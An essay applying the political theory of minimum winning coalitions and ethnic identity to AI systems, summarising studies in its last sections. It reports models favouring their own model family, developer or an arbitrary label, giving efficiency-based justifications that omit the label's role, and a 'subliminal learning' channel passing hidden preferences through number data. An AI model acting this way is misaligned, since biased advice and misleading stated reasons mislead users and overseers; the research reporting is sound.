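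When outsiders can join a winning group, the difficulty of joining limits what each member can keep. Smaller winning groups need higher barriers because their members' larger shares are more tempting to outsiders. These barriers needn't be financial. Fearon says he would find it very hard to join the National Rifle Association, the American gun-owners' lobby, even if it were handing out large benefits. Learning a language, changing one's religion or cutting off one's family can be a much higher barrier.

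The economists Francesco Caselli and W. J. Coleman argue that a coalition that wins control of a country's land or minerals must then keep out people who pretend to belong, for instance when they apply for land titles. Skin colour is harder to fake than a creed, so a coalition that uses it can hold its gains better. In the example with 100 people, if passing as a member costs less than 1/100 of the prize, everyone will pass, and the winners will end up with no more than they would have had by sharing equally. Potential winners can foresee this, so they have no reason to start a fight that costs anything at all. On this argument, the cost of passing affects both whether groups fight over the prize and which label they use.

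Fearon predicts that winners will redefine their category if outsiders find a way in, and takes an example from the political scientist Donald Horowitz. In seventeenth-century North America, English colonists called themselves Christians and called African slaves heathens. Some slaves then converted, which threatened to make baptism a way out of slavery. After about 1680 the colonists switched to "whites" and "blacks", a line no slave could cross by converting. The timing fits the prediction well, although Horowitz used the case to make a different point, that no single marker defines ethnicity.

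Chandra accepts the core of this reasoning but thinks that both Fearon and the two economists overstate how fixed ethnic identities are. Helen can move freely from "black" to "West Indian", so a coalition of West Indians can't keep her out even if she has called herself black all her life. A category is closed only to people who lack the attributes for it. The relevant size is therefore the number of people who could claim membership once there are benefits to share, which may be much larger than the number who claim it now. Some Lomwe, for example, became Chewa for Banda's census.

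Chandra also points out that the argument is not specific to ethnicity. "Descendants of landowners" and "children of Communists" are hard to join too, and governments have sorted people by such labels. She concludes that these theories are about all categories based on descent. The argument is therefore less useful for explaining why politics is so often ethnic, but it can apply to any population with attributes that are hard to change, perhaps including AI systems.

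### When there is no reason to keep people out

All of this assumes that the prize is spoils, which Fearon calls "pork". His test is to pick two people at random and ask whether a government could make both of them better off at everyone else's expense. It always can with jobs and contracts, but it can't with abortion policy if one is a firm supporter and the other a firm opponent, because they want different things from the policy.

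If most opinions are near the middle, politicians compete for the median voter and have reason to include people. Taxation is Fearon's main example. If the government taxes all incomes at the same rate and spends the money equally on everyone, each extra dollar of spending per head costs someone on twice the average income two dollars and someone on half the average fifty cents. Richer people can also afford more public services, but if the difference in price matters more to them, they will want less spending than the poor do. Incomes bunch around a middle, so opinions about spending will too. An extra supporter of moderate taxes takes nothing from the others, so they have no reason to exclude him.

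Opinions can also be polarised. Suppose 70% of a country want one official language, 30% want another, and hardly anyone likes a compromise. People's preferences already determine which side they are on, so nobody needs to search for a category of the right size. The minority can try to convert people or threaten to make trouble, as independence movements do, but it can't join the winners without giving up what it wants.

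Fearon can therefore explain ethnic politics in two ways. Groups may divide because ethnicity is a convenient way to restrict a prize, or because their members want different laws. An analyst can't tell which from the votes alone. Banda's ban on the Tumbuka language gave its speakers a reason to oppose him that had little to do with the size of any group. Many issues involve both spoils and policy. A military base, for example, brings jobs to a district, and its location may also affect the country's defence.

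If the argument about spoils is right, ethnic coalitions should be more common where politicians have more jobs and contracts to give out. Fearon offers some evidence for this, which he acknowledges is weak. In the United States, ethnic coalitions have been more typical of city politics, which is largely about jobs and contracts, than of national politics. They declined after reformers in the early twentieth century put more of those jobs under merit rules. Across 81 countries, those with more ethnic groups also tend to have higher government spending relative to the economy. But that relationship is not statistically significant after he controls for income per head, and a count of ethnic groups does not measure how far politics divides along ethnic lines. The American cases are more persuasive, although city voters differed from the national electorate in other ways, such as how many were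 recent immigrants.

*Ethnic Groups' Access to State Power and Group Size* (2020) finds an inverted U, in which groups of middling relative size are the most likely to have a share of central power. In its model, the group in power can either exclude the other group or share control in proportion to population. Rulers have more reason to include a larger group because it would do more damage in a conflict, but they also give up more income by sharing with it. If they share equally with everyone, their income per head falls by a fifth when they are 80% of the population and by four-fifths when they are 20%. Small groups are therefore easy to exclude because they pose little threat, while a small ruling group may refuse to admit a large majority because it would lose too much income. Exclusion thus depends partly on the size of the group already in power, which a simple search for the smallest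 majority would miss.

### Labels that last too long

The size argument does not easily explain why some labels persist when a smaller winning category is available. Whites were almost 90% of the population of the United States in 1950. White Protestants were probably still a majority on their own, and could have divided the spoils among fewer people. Politicians did sometimes campaign against Catholics, but the line between white and black remained far more important.

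Fearon's coordination game offers an explanation. Suppose River-speakers have governed the invented province for a generation. Catholics would each get 27% more by ruling as Catholics, yet no Catholic gains by being the first to vote that way. If the 13 Hill-speaking Catholics vote "Catholic", at least 29 of the 42 River-speaking Catholics must join them before "Catholic" overtakes "River-speaker". Until Catholics expect that many to switch, they lose nothing by voting by language as everyone else does. Fearon thinks a pattern like this can come to seem natural, because everyone correctly expects it to continue. He concedes that how it began may be a question for historians and not for a general theory.

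This explanation saves the model but weakens its predictions, because no outcome could then count against the theory. If the smallest winning category forms, size explains it, and if another forms, habit does. Making different predictions for settled and unsettled times would reduce the problem. In a settled arena, the best guess is the label already in use, as long as it can still win. The size argument should do better just after a change that forces everyone to guess again at once, such as a new border, a ban on parties or a higher threshold. Zambia partly supports this, since candidates there adapted quickly to the ban on parties but slowly to its end.

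### The majority that nobody uses

Coalitions of women against men have almost never competed for government spoils, though by the criteria so far sex ought to be one of the most useful cleavages in politics. Women are slightly more than half of most electorates, and everybody knows it. Membership is visible and very hard to change. Fearon reports that when he asked undergraduates to play his game, many wrote down their gender.

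He suggests that the reason is the household. Suppose there are 52 women and 48 men, and "women" wins the prize. A married couple who pool their money receive 1/52 of it between them. If "human beings" had won, they would have received 2/100, which is slightly more. So only women who don't share an income with a man gain from the victory. In the invented province, a Catholic couple would receive 2/55 if "Catholic" won. Members gain most from a category that includes whole families, as categories based on descent usually do.

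Chandra's rule about brothers and sisters points to the same conclusion. She suggests that people may feel more attached to categories they share with their siblings, or behave less selfishly within them, though she doesn't claim to have shown it. Eye colour is a useful comparison because it is also inherited and visible. Helen's eyes are dark brown and her brother's are light brown, so a party of dark-eyed people would split her family.

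The household explanation is plausible, but it implies that gender should matter more where couples pool less, or for benefits they can't share, and Fearon does not test this. He also thinks some scholars of gender would say that men already monopolise the spoils more or less everywhere. On that view, gender is already in use as a cleavage, and for a long time only men could vote. We would still need to explain why women, who are now the majority in most electorates, have not voted as a bloc to take the spoils.

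## Allowing for the cases where larger coalitions form

Many governments bring in partners they don't need, although by the size argument a government that already has the support of 55% of a country can only lose by doing so. In the decades after 1945, when no party had a majority in a parliamentary democracy, almost a quarter of the governments that formed contained parties they didn't need, and more than a third had no majority at all. The size argument has a mixed record in ethnic politics too, but most of its failures there follow a pattern that an analyst can allow for in advance.

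### Spare partners in divided societies

Bormann (2019), in *Uncertainty, Cleavages, and Ethnic Coalitions*, studied governments in 134 ethnically divided societies between 1946 and 2009. Each time a government could form, his statistical model compares the coalition leaders chose with the others available. He found that leaders frequently chose oversized coalitions, whatever the country's institutional rules, unless their own group was an overwhelming majority.

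*Alternatives in Mobilization* (Birnir and Şatana 2022) cites Bormann's work as evidence that oversized ethnic coalitions are more common than minimum winning ones. This is weaker evidence against Riker than it sounds, because there are usually far more ways to form an oversized coalition. In the parliament of five parties, 13 of the 16 winning combinations contain a party they don't need, so leaders who picked a winning combination at random would choose an oversized one about 80% of the time. Bormann's method is more informative than a count because it accounts for the available alternatives.

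He argues that leaders build larger coalitions because they are unsure of their support. A Catholic leader may have followers who speak the opposition's language, and the opposition can appeal to them on that basis. If only four in five members of each group follow their leaders, a coalition whose groups make up 65% of the population has the support of 52%, so it looks oversized in a census but has only a narrow majority.

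Like Riker's appeal to uncertainty, this could explain any oversized coalition after the fact, but Bormann also predicts which partners leaders will choose. They should prefer groups that share a language, religion or race with their own, because followers who are tempted to change sides will then mostly move to another member of the coalition. He collected data on these divisions within ethnic groups and found that leaders tended to choose oversized coalitions whose members shared as many of these markers as possible, and that such coalitions lasted longer than more mixed ones.

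The invented province of 100 voters shows what a leader gains from this. If its 55 Catholics govern alone, the 28 River-speaking Protestants they exclude can campaign as River-speakers, a category of 70 that includes 42 of the Catholics. If the 70 River-speakers govern alone, the Hill-speaking Catholics can campaign as Catholics, a category of 55. But if all the River-speakers and Catholics govern together, only the 17 Hill-speaking Protestants are left out. They can campaign as Hill-speakers (30) or as Protestants (45), and neither category is a majority.

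That security reduces each member's share from about 2.2 jobs to 1.4, because 120 jobs are split among 83 people instead of 55. The outsiders could still combine two labels, since "Hill-speaker or Protestant" has 58 members, but a joint label is harder to campaign on.

Voters' expectations about coalitions also matter, because people often vote for whichever side they think others will join. Lee and Stevenson (2026) ran survey experiments with more than 20,000 people in ten countries. People expected a government that had enough seats to win, was led by the largest party and contained parties with compatible ideologies. In the five-party parliament they would therefore expect the party with 40 seats to lead, whereas the strictest version of the size principle leaves it out in favour of the parties with 26 and 25. The experiments did not measure what party leaders do, but a leader may find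 it hard to win votes for a coalition that nobody expects.

### Sharing with people who might fight

In Riker's theory, losers can only accept their losses or bargain, but an excluded ethnic group may be able to start a war. Bormann and Steinwand (2020), in *Power-Sharing Coalitions and Ethnic Armed Conflict*, argue that rulers form larger coalitions when they are less certain how much violence to expect from radical subgroups. A ruler who underestimates the radicals may offer them too little, and they may rebel. In the model, even a ruler who cares only about power shares it with the leaders of these subgroups to reduce that risk.

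Suppose 55 winners share a prize equally and are considering whether to admit an excluded group of 10. Admitting the group would cut each winner's share from 1/55 to 1/65 of the prize, or by about 15%. This is worthwhile if leaving the group out would lead to fighting that destroyed, on average, more than 15% of the prize, for example if there were an even chance of a war that destroyed a third of it. Admitting all 45 outsiders would cut each winner's share by 45%, so the winners usually lose less by admitting a small group that can fight than by admitting everybody.

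The same calculation explains why some rulers prefer to take the risk. A ruling group of 20 that admits 30 outsiders gives up 60% of its share, more than it would lose in many wars. *When Ethnic Exclusion Is Good Politics* (Choi 2012) found that excluding ethnic groups politically benefits non-democratic leaders who depend on a small winning coalition, even though it makes armed conflict more likely.

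Whether sharing power prevents war is hard to test because rulers tend to share it where they already expect trouble. A simple comparison can therefore make sharing look useless or even harmful. *Executive Power Sharing in the Face of Civil War* accounts for this by including the government's decision to share power in its statistical model. It finds that governments share power in anticipation of conflict, and that doing so reduces civil conflict.

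Bormann and Steinwand make a similar correction. Another version of their paper, also called *Power-Sharing Coalitions and Ethnic Armed Conflict*, covers 137 states between 1946 and 2013. In it, they find that including dangerous and internally divided groups lowers the risk of ethnic armed conflict, and that the estimated benefit grows once they account for how rulers choose their partners. They report that sharing power slightly increases the risk of coups in the 2020 version, but has a negligible effect in the other. Either way, a dangerous group that joins the government remains a threat, since its leaders can still try to seize power from inside.

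The number of votes needed to win may therefore be the wrong threshold. If losers can fight, a coalition needs enough members both to win and to survive the losers' response. Which extra members it takes in should depend on how much damage each group could do, not just on the group's size.

### The identity the losers raise in reply

Losers can also try to change which identity the contest is about. Birnir and Şatana predict that when a minimum winning coalition leaves out a large minority, or gives it too little, the minority will appeal to another identity that it shares with the majority. They call the resulting coalition a Challenger's Winning Coalition. It may be oversized, but a small share is better than nothing for people who are now excluded.

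This complicates the usual view that shared identities calm politics. In Switzerland, for example, French-speakers and Italian-speakers are both mostly Catholic, whereas in Sri Lanka most Sinhalese are Buddhists and most Tamils are Hindus. Birnir and Şatana accept that a shared religion can reduce conflict but argue that it can also let a minority's leaders appeal to the majority's followers. Which effect dominates depends on the relative sizes of the groups.

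The losers' motive is clear, but it is less obvious why members of the majority would join them. In the invented province, a River-speaking Catholic gets about 2.2 jobs under a Catholic government and would get only 1.7 under a government of all River-speakers, so he should stay with the Catholics if they share equally. But if Catholic leaders keep more than about a fifth of the jobs, an ordinary Catholic does better in a River-speaking coalition that shares equally. Challengers should therefore do best against a coalition that is the right size but whose leaders keep too many of the jobs.

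In *The Challenger's Winning Coalition*, Birnir and Şatana tested part of their hypothesis by studying when religion becomes an issue in civil wars between ethnic groups. They used data on the religion and relative size of all ethnic groups in civil war from 1975 to 2015. Minorities that shared a religion with the majority were more likely to make it an issue the closer the two populations were in size. This makes sense if leaders are counting followers, since a group of 45 in a population of 100 has to win over only six people to reach 51, while a group of 10 has to win over 41.

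The result supports the idea that group size affects which identity leaders choose. It doesn't show that the choice works, because a minority can fight in the name of a shared religion without attracting anyone from the majority. The test also includes only groups that were already at war, so it provides little evidence of how often a shared religion prevents war. Two groups in the same religious family may belong to different sects, and that difference could itself explain why religion becomes an issue between them. Birnir and Şatana examine this rival explanation in their book, along with cases from five countries.

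One of their cases is Uganda, where the important divisions after independence in 1962 were mainly ethnic and regional. The first leader, Milton Obote, was a Langi from the north, supported by the Acholi, another northern people. Idi Amin, also a northerner but from a different people, overthrew him and purged Langi and Acholi soldiers from the army. Obote later returned to power. Tito Okello, an Acholi general, replaced him, and Yoweri Museveni, from the south-west, then drove Okello out.

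The Acholi are less than 5% of Ugandans, so they had little hope of regaining power by organising as Acholi. In the late 1980s two Acholi, Alice Lakwena and Joseph Kony, led rebellions in the name of religion instead. Most Ugandans are Christians, so a movement that claimed to act for the Holy Spirit could in principle recruit outside the north. Lakwena attracted fighters from other peoples as she marched towards the capital, but the army defeated her in 1987. Kony's Lord's Resistance Army never came close to building a majority, and many of the civilians it killed and abducted were Acholi.

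Birnir and Şatana's theory helps explain why the rebels changed their appeal, but not why the new appeal failed. Uganda also fits the theory's size condition only loosely, because a people who make up less than 5% of the population aren't a large minority. It fits better if we treat northerners as the excluded group. Many of Lakwena's followers presumably joined because they believed in her spirits, which is consistent with the theory.

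Winners can also appeal to the shared identity before their rivals do, so an analyst who watches only the losers could miss the change. Joko Widodo won Indonesia's presidency in 2014 with a strongly secular campaign. In 2019, when religion was becoming more important in the country's elections, he chose Ma'ruf Amin, an eminent Muslim cleric, as his running mate.

### When there are too many poor people

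Class is an obvious alternative to ethnicity, since the poor are a majority in many countries and usually belong to several ethnic groups. Huber (2014), in *Ethnicity or class?*, uses the size argument to explain why the poor often don't vote together. He suggests that there may be too many of them for a party of the poor to be worth joining.

In his model everyone is rich or poor and belongs to an ethnic majority or an ethnic minority. A party can promise benefits to an entire class or an entire ethnic group, but not to part of one. Suppose 55 of the province's 100 voters belong to the ethnic majority and 60 are poor. The poor members of the ethnic majority decide the election, because both a party of the poor and a party of the ethnic majority would reward them. With 120 jobs to distribute, the party of the poor can promise each supporter at most two. The ethnic party has only 55 people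 to reward, so it can match that offer with ten jobs left over.

The ethnic party therefore wins, and its leader keeps the ten jobs because he doesn't need to offer more than his rival can. If only 52 people were poor, the party of the poor would have the smaller majority and win instead. Huber predicts that ethnic politics becomes more likely as the number of poor people rises, but only if the ethnic majority is small enough for its party to offer each member more than the party of the poor can. He remarks that it would be hard to win in Norway as the party of white people.

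The voting system can change which coalition forms. Under proportional representation, the rich and the ethnic minority can each have a party and form a coalition after the election. If 46 of the 55 members of the ethnic majority are poor, this coalition includes everyone else, 54 in all, and is smaller than either the ethnic majority or the poor.

The source of the money also matters. Huber starts with revenue that arrives regardless of who wins, such as income from oil or foreign aid. If the government instead taxes the earnings of the rich, an ethnic party has to give benefits to the rich members of its own group, who then work less. This leaves less to share, so a party of the poor can win even if it is somewhat larger than the ethnic party.

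Huber argues that a party of the poor can't credibly promise benefits to only the poorest 51%, because incomes near the middle are too similar. In a 2002 survey of Brazilian households, the respondent at the median had 235 reais and the one at the 52nd percentile had 241. It would be very hard to pay one and exclude the other. Under one set of assumptions, Huber calculates that voters should expect a class party's benefits to reach about the 69th percentile in Brazil and the 64th in Bulgaria. An analyst should therefore count the people who would probably benefit from a category, who may be far more numerous than its label suggests.

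Huber tested the model on 39 countries, measuring ethnic voting by how much the parties' supporters differ in ethnic make-up. He expected inequality to be associated with more ethnic voting mainly where ethnic polarisation is low, because where it is high a small ethnic majority is available at almost any level of inequality. The results mostly fit this. Inequality made little difference at average levels of polarisation, but it was associated with more ethnic voting in countries more than one standard deviation below the average.

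This is weak evidence, because it comes from only 63 or 64 observations, and 23 of the countries had just one survey. The polarisation measure is also a problem, because it gives the same score, 0.36, to a country divided 90 to 10 and to a country with ten equal groups. In Huber's model these are opposite cases, since the first has an ethnic majority that is too large to be useful and the second has no ethnic majority. The countries where inequality mattered could be of either kind.

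### Close elections and small groups

The identity that people put first can change within months. In *Political Competition and Ethnic Identification in Africa*, Eifert, Miguel and Posner (2010) used 35,505 responses from 22 surveys in ten African countries between 1999 and 2004. The surveys asked people which group, apart from their nationality, they felt they belonged to "first and foremost". On average, 31% named a tribe or language group and 36% named a class or occupation.

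In surveys taken in the same country at different distances from a closely contested presidential election, people were 1.8 percentage points more likely to name an ethnic group for each month nearer to the election. Someone asked within a month of such an election was therefore almost 22 points more likely to do so than someone asked a year before or after it. The effect shrank as the winner's margin grew, and vanished at a margin of about 40 points. More than half of the increase came from people who would otherwise have named their class or occupation.

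This pattern is much easier to explain if people turn to ethnicity when it can help them win something than if their loyalties are fixed. The sample has only ten countries, but the result survived dropping any one of them and reducing the data to 22 survey averages. The study couldn't establish whether politicians had stirred up ethnic feeling or voters had worked out for themselves what was at stake.

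People in groups that made up at least 10% of the population were no more likely to identify ethnically than people in smaller groups, which the size argument doesn't easily explain. If people chose identities only to help them win, members of small groups should have turned to class or religion more often. Eifert and colleagues suggest that when politicians mobilise one group, the others mobilise to defend themselves, so ethnicity becomes more important to everyone.

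The survey categories may also hide some of the effect of size. The researchers counted both tribes and language groups as ethnic. A Bisa who starts to describe himself as a Bemba-speaker has moved from a small category to a large one, as Posner's theory predicts, but both answers count as ethnic. The finding is therefore better evidence against the idea that members of small groups stop identifying ethnically than against the idea that they look for a larger ethnic category.

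Analysts should therefore expect a cleavage to matter most when a contest is approaching and closely fought. They also shouldn't assume that groups too small to win will stay unorganised, because these groups may organise in response to one that is large enough to win.

### Adding the corrections to the count

The simplest correction is to allow for disloyalty. Suppose that each voter in the invented province has a 10% chance of deserting his coalition, independently of the others, and that no outsiders join. The 55 Catholics can lose only four people and still have 51 votes, so they win about 35% of the time. A Catholic can then expect about 0.75 jobs, compared with 1.7 for a member of the River-speaking coalition, which is almost certain to win. Language is now a better choice than religion, which was better when everyone was loyal.

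However, if one outsider in ten also crosses over to the Catholics, they win about 88% of the time and can expect 1.9 jobs each, so religion is the better choice again. The case for a large margin depends on the net loss of support, so a high rate of desertion doesn't justify one if the other side is losing people just as fast.

The analyst should next ask whether any excluded group could fight, and whether the winners would lose less by admitting it than from the damage it could do. The analyst should then list the labels that the losers share with some of the winners, and check which cover a majority. Under a Catholic government, the label to watch is "River-speaker", which becomes more dangerous if the Catholic leaders keep a large part of the prize for themselves.

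With so many corrections available, an analyst could explain almost any coalition after it forms. Before the result is known, the analyst therefore has to write down estimates of loyalty, of who can fight and of how the losers are most likely to respond. If the coalition that forms is much larger than those estimates allow, the size argument has failed in that arena.

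## Which identities AI systems have, and which they act on

At least seven labels accurately describe a copy of a language model that does the purchasing for a shipping company. It is one running instance among thousands. It has a persona, the character its instructions give it, perhaps "Marta from procurement". It runs on one set of weights and belongs to a lineage of models. A firm owns it, some nation's law governs it, and it is an AI. Applying the size argument to such systems requires listing these labels before looking at how the systems behave, as with the voters of the invented province, and then asking who else could claim each label once there was something to win.

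### Seven labels and who could fake them

A useful label has to be hard to acquire and easy to see. A Chewa villager's parentage meets both conditions fairly well, but the attributes of AI systems meet them less well, mainly because the systems usually interact through text.

| Identity category | What makes a system a member | Can other systems check? | Cheapest way to fake or change it |
|---|---|---|---|
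| Instance | being one particular running process | only with the host computer's records | start another copy |
| Persona | instructions in the prompt | only by watching how it behaves | rewrite the prompt |
| Weights | an identical file of numbers | yes with the file, no through a chat window | fine-tune it once |
| Lineage | descent from the same base model | partly, from habits of style | give another family's name, or imitate it through distillation |
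| Firm | a company's ownership or control | through contracts and signed accounts, not from conversation | give another firm's name |
| Nation | the law of the developer's, owner's or server's country | seldom, and the three can differ | move the servers |
| AI-hood | being a machine | not reliably over text | claim to be human |

Weights give the most exact category, since two files are either identical or not, but even a little further training can remove a model from it. If the shipping company fine-tunes its purchasing model on last year's invoices, the model no longer matches the other copies, though its lineage stays the same because lineage depends on descent. Distillation, in which engineers train one model on another's outputs, blurs lineage, because the distilled model can pick up its teacher's manner without descending from it.

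A system's ownership and nationality depend on contracts and courts, so a model can't discover them by inspecting itself. They can also differ from its lineage. Suppose a Brazilian company downloads Qwen, a model family from the Chinese firm Alibaba, fine-tunes it and runs it on servers in Ireland. The system's lineage is Qwen, its firm is Brazilian, and Brazil, China and Ireland each have some claim to it.

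Being an AI is the hardest of the seven identities to change, because no machine can become human. But it isn't easy to see, since a system can deny being a machine in one sentence and a person can just as easily pretend to be a machine. If it were easy to see, it would be an excellent category for excluding outsiders.

The fine-tuning experiments by Hao and Ho suggest that developers can also influence which of these labels a system treats as its self. A political leader has to persuade people to put one membership first, whereas a developer may be able to train a system to do so.

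### What a name in the prompt can switch on

Members of a lineage might share traits as well as ancestry. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect called subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data unrelated to the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*.

1. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.

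2. They throw away any answer that contains anything except numbers.

3. They fine-tune a "student", built on the same base model, on the numbers that remain.

4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it sometimes names cats far more often than before.

If this worked reliably, a lineage could pass preferences among its members in a form that looked meaningless to everyone else. Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. It appeared when they used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on, but it weakened when the add-on was very small or very large and disappeared when they retrained all the weights. They tested mainly two small open models. The effect is more dependable in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't check whether the same explanation holds.

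Their most useful result on identity is that a trained preference can depend on which name the prompt gives the model. They trained a Qwen model on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher model, under a prompt that told the student it was ChatGPT. Under that prompt, up to 98% of its answers about favourite animals mentioned wolves, compared with 9% before training. With the same weights and a prompt that told it that it was Qwen, as the default prompt does, the figure was about 1%. In other runs, switching the trained add-on off everywhere except at the word "Qwen" preserved most of the effect.

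Two systems with identical weights can behave quite differently because their operators give them different names. An analyst who counted a lineage's members from its family tree would miss this difference.

### Helping the same model family

*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on lineage. All three researchers list Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, as an affiliation. The paper studies how five models treat one another: Kimi K3, Grok 4.3, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. In each of seven settings, one model had a chance to help, comfort or protect another. In one setting, a model is running jobs on shared computers with just enough capacity to meet its deadline when a second model arrives that can't begin work unless the first gives up places in the queue.

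Claude and Gemini did more for members of their own family than for other families, while Grok did less for other Groks. Averaged over the settings, the gap was at most 13 percentage points. Claude favoured its own family in five of the seven settings, though one of those gaps did not replicate. Gemini's favouritism came mainly from two settings, one where it managed another agent and one where it saw a struggling peer's messages.

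Cassel and colleagues then separated the effect of a co-worker's label from the effect of its true identity. Claude could share resources with a co-worker, and the researchers sometimes told it that a GPT model was Claude or that a Claude model was GPT. Claude shared with the GPT model labelled as Claude 51% of the time and with the Claude model labelled as GPT 15% of the time. The label had a robust effect, but the co-worker's true identity had no statistically significant effect.

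Claude's explanations didn't usually mention this. In 76% of sessions where the peer carried a Claude label, Claude described sharing as "maximizing efficiency", and in 87% of sessions where the peer carried another label, it defended keeping the resources as a need to focus on its own task. Claude rated Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at about 75 out of 100 each, so a difference in perceived ability doesn't explain the gap.

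The researchers suggest that a model might have a fair reason to trust its own family, because similar systems reason in similar ways. That would justify favouring actual members of the family, but it is a poor reason to trust a label that anyone can type, and Claude had no proof that the label was true.

An agent's role also mattered. Across Claude, Gemini and GPT, agents comforted another agent in 43% of cases when they were managing it and 14% when it was a peer. Role isn't in the list of seven because an operator assigns it for the length of a task. But people organise by occupation, so an analyst could reasonably add it.

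#### Nine to 25 agents and a false label

Most of these settings involved two systems at a time, but politics needs a group. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) put together nine, 12 or 25 agents, using open-weight models from three, four or five families: Gemma, GPT-OSS, Nemotron, Qwen and GLM.

The agents played two games. In one, at least three-quarters of them had to vote for the same candidate to elect a leader. In the other, they voted to remove members until only a few remained, and each removal needed roughly two-thirds of the votes. In every round, each agent voted and sent a message to two others of its choice. Agents gained nothing from having a leader or survivors from their own family.

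The researchers recorded who switched to whose vote, used an algorithm to find clusters of agreement, and scored how well the clusters matched the families. A score near zero means no match and one means a perfect match. They ran each version 50 times.

| What the agents saw | Leader election | Removal |
|---|---|---|
| no family names | 0.02–0.08 | 0.02–0.08 |
| true family names | 0.24–0.53 | 0.55–0.76 |
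| shuffled names, scored by the name shown | 0.18–0.35 | 0.55–0.69 |
| shuffled names, scored by the true family | 0.04–0.18 | 0.03–0.29 |

When names were shuffled, agents clustered far more with those who shared their false name than with members of their real model family. Scores for clustering by real family were highest in a nine-agent group where the shuffling had to give every member of one family the same false name, so the two groupings overlapped. Agents also formed factions around colours such as teal and maroon, so a model family's reputation can't be the whole reason.

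The agents could in principle have recognised members of their own model family by their writing. When the researchers scored the messages, each model predicted its own family's writing better than other families', even without names. But the difference was tiny, and without names the agents did not cluster by family.

These factions hurt the groups' performance. In the cooperative tasks, groups that saw the family names took about 30% more rounds and generated 55% more tokens to reach a decision, and their success rate fell from 96% to 81%. Groups with names also got fewer hard science questions right when the elected leader's answer counted as the group's.

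Factions were about as strong when all families were the same size as when one was larger. This is mild evidence against a size effect, but the size argument makes no prediction here because there was nothing to divide.

#### Believing the family when it is wrong

Agents can also favour their own group by trusting what its members tell them. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave 12 open-weight models questions with one correct answer and showed them the same wrong answer from seven peers. With no group labels, the models abandoned their own answer for the peers' 13.3% of the time.

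| How the researchers divided the peers | Wrong answer from own group | Wrong answer from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| "Group Blue" and "Group Green" | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| own model family and GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| AI and human | 17.4% | 11.8% |

The 16.4% for a model's own family and the 11.8% for humans may differ from 13.3% only by chance. The family difference is close to statistically significant, since 10 of the 12 models followed their own family more, and it becomes clear when one small model that behaved unlike the rest is left out. The other family was always GPT, so the 6.9% could partly reflect what the models had learned about GPT in particular.

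Seeing one peer answer correctly makes people less likely to go along with a group's wrong answer, but it did not have this effect on models. When that peer came from the other group, models followed their own group's wrong answer more often, at a rate of 21.4%.

When the researchers asked the models to reason step by step before answering, the rate without labels fell to 6.7%, and most of the group effects shrank and were no longer significant. This matters for prediction because the systems most likely to contest anything important will probably reason before they act. But Cassel and colleagues found family bias in models that do reason, so reasoning does not always remove the bias.

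Another test identified peers by a credential instead of a family name. Models followed wrong answers 19.6% of the time when the peers were described as "safety-aligned" and 6.2% of the time when the peers were described as not safety-aligned. If AI systems ever divide by alignment, as one reader of the essay on allied AIs predicted, they may at first rely on unchecked claims of alignment.

### Favouring the developer

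Firm and lineage are hard to tell apart for a model like Claude, because Anthropic makes no rival model family. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model tilts its advice towards its own maker, and most of its tests name the company.

In one test, a user mentions a possible investment in a named AI company and asks how likely the "AI bubble" is to burst within five years. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic than when it was one of five others. GPT models gave the same answers for every company, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. The models might have taken the question to be about the named company's prospects, so the researchers also used a tweet that criticised language models and tagged a company in passing. They asked how likely it was that any company would build general AI from language models.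 Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 again favoured Anthropic, and Gemini again leaned against Google.

In a subtler test, a user with an interesting job has an offer of a duller but better-paid one, and asks only for research papers on how much interesting work matters. The models usually treat one paper, on reshaping one's own job, as a reason to accept. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. When the offer came from Anthropic, it also described the paper as a stronger reason to move, and it disclosed a possible conflict of interest in about 55% of answers.

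The researchers also asked coding agents to pick the best of four answers to each question in a file. One model wrote all the answers, and the researchers labelled them at random with the names of different models, so an unbiased judge would pick each label 25% of the time. On a set of mathematical proofs, Anthropic's Claude Code picked answers labelled Claude Opus 3 37% of the time and those labelled GPT-4o 26%. OpenAI's Codex favoured the GPT-4o label on a set of everyday requests but not on the proofs. A mild instruction, to load only what was needed for a fair assessment, removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. An instruction to load only the questions and answers removed it in both.

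Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google in these experiments, but it favoured other Gemini models in those by Cassel and colleagues. A system can therefore favour models from its own family without favouring the company that owns it, so an analyst should count lineage and firm as separate categories even when the same systems belong to both. A stronger test would check whether two model families from one developer, such as Google's Gemini and Gemma, favour each other.

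Betley and colleagues warn that their tests don't rank firms fairly. They developed the tests mostly on Claude models, so the tests are more likely to detect Claude's biases than those of other models. Many of the effects are also small. Favourable investment advice also falls short of taking a firm's side in a fight over who controls it.

#### Nations

None of these experiments isolates nationality. The investment test included five American companies but only one Chinese company, DeepSeek, so a national bias can't be distinguished from an opinion about DeepSeek. The group experiments come closer, because Qwen and GLM have Chinese developers and the other three families have American ones. It would be easy to check whether Qwen and GLM agents agreed with each other more than with the rest, but the main tests score the clusters only by family or colour.

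A model might favour American companies because its training text does, so a national bias would not show that AI systems had organised by nation. Nationality would become a salient cleavage among them only if they acted on it when a prize depended on it. Governments may create this division directly by deciding which systems have access to which computers, whatever the systems' own leanings.

### Groups that mean nothing

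Since colours produced factions as readily as family names, perhaps any label will do. The psychologist Henri Tajfel showed in 1970 that people sorted into meaningless groups give more to members of their own group. Researchers call this kind of experiment the minimal-group design, and several have now tried it on language models. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) describes work by Messi Lee in which agents sorted into arbitrary groups favoured their own when dividing points once. In simulations of 500 turns, Lee also found that agents' trust in their own group reinforced itself when the labels were visible.

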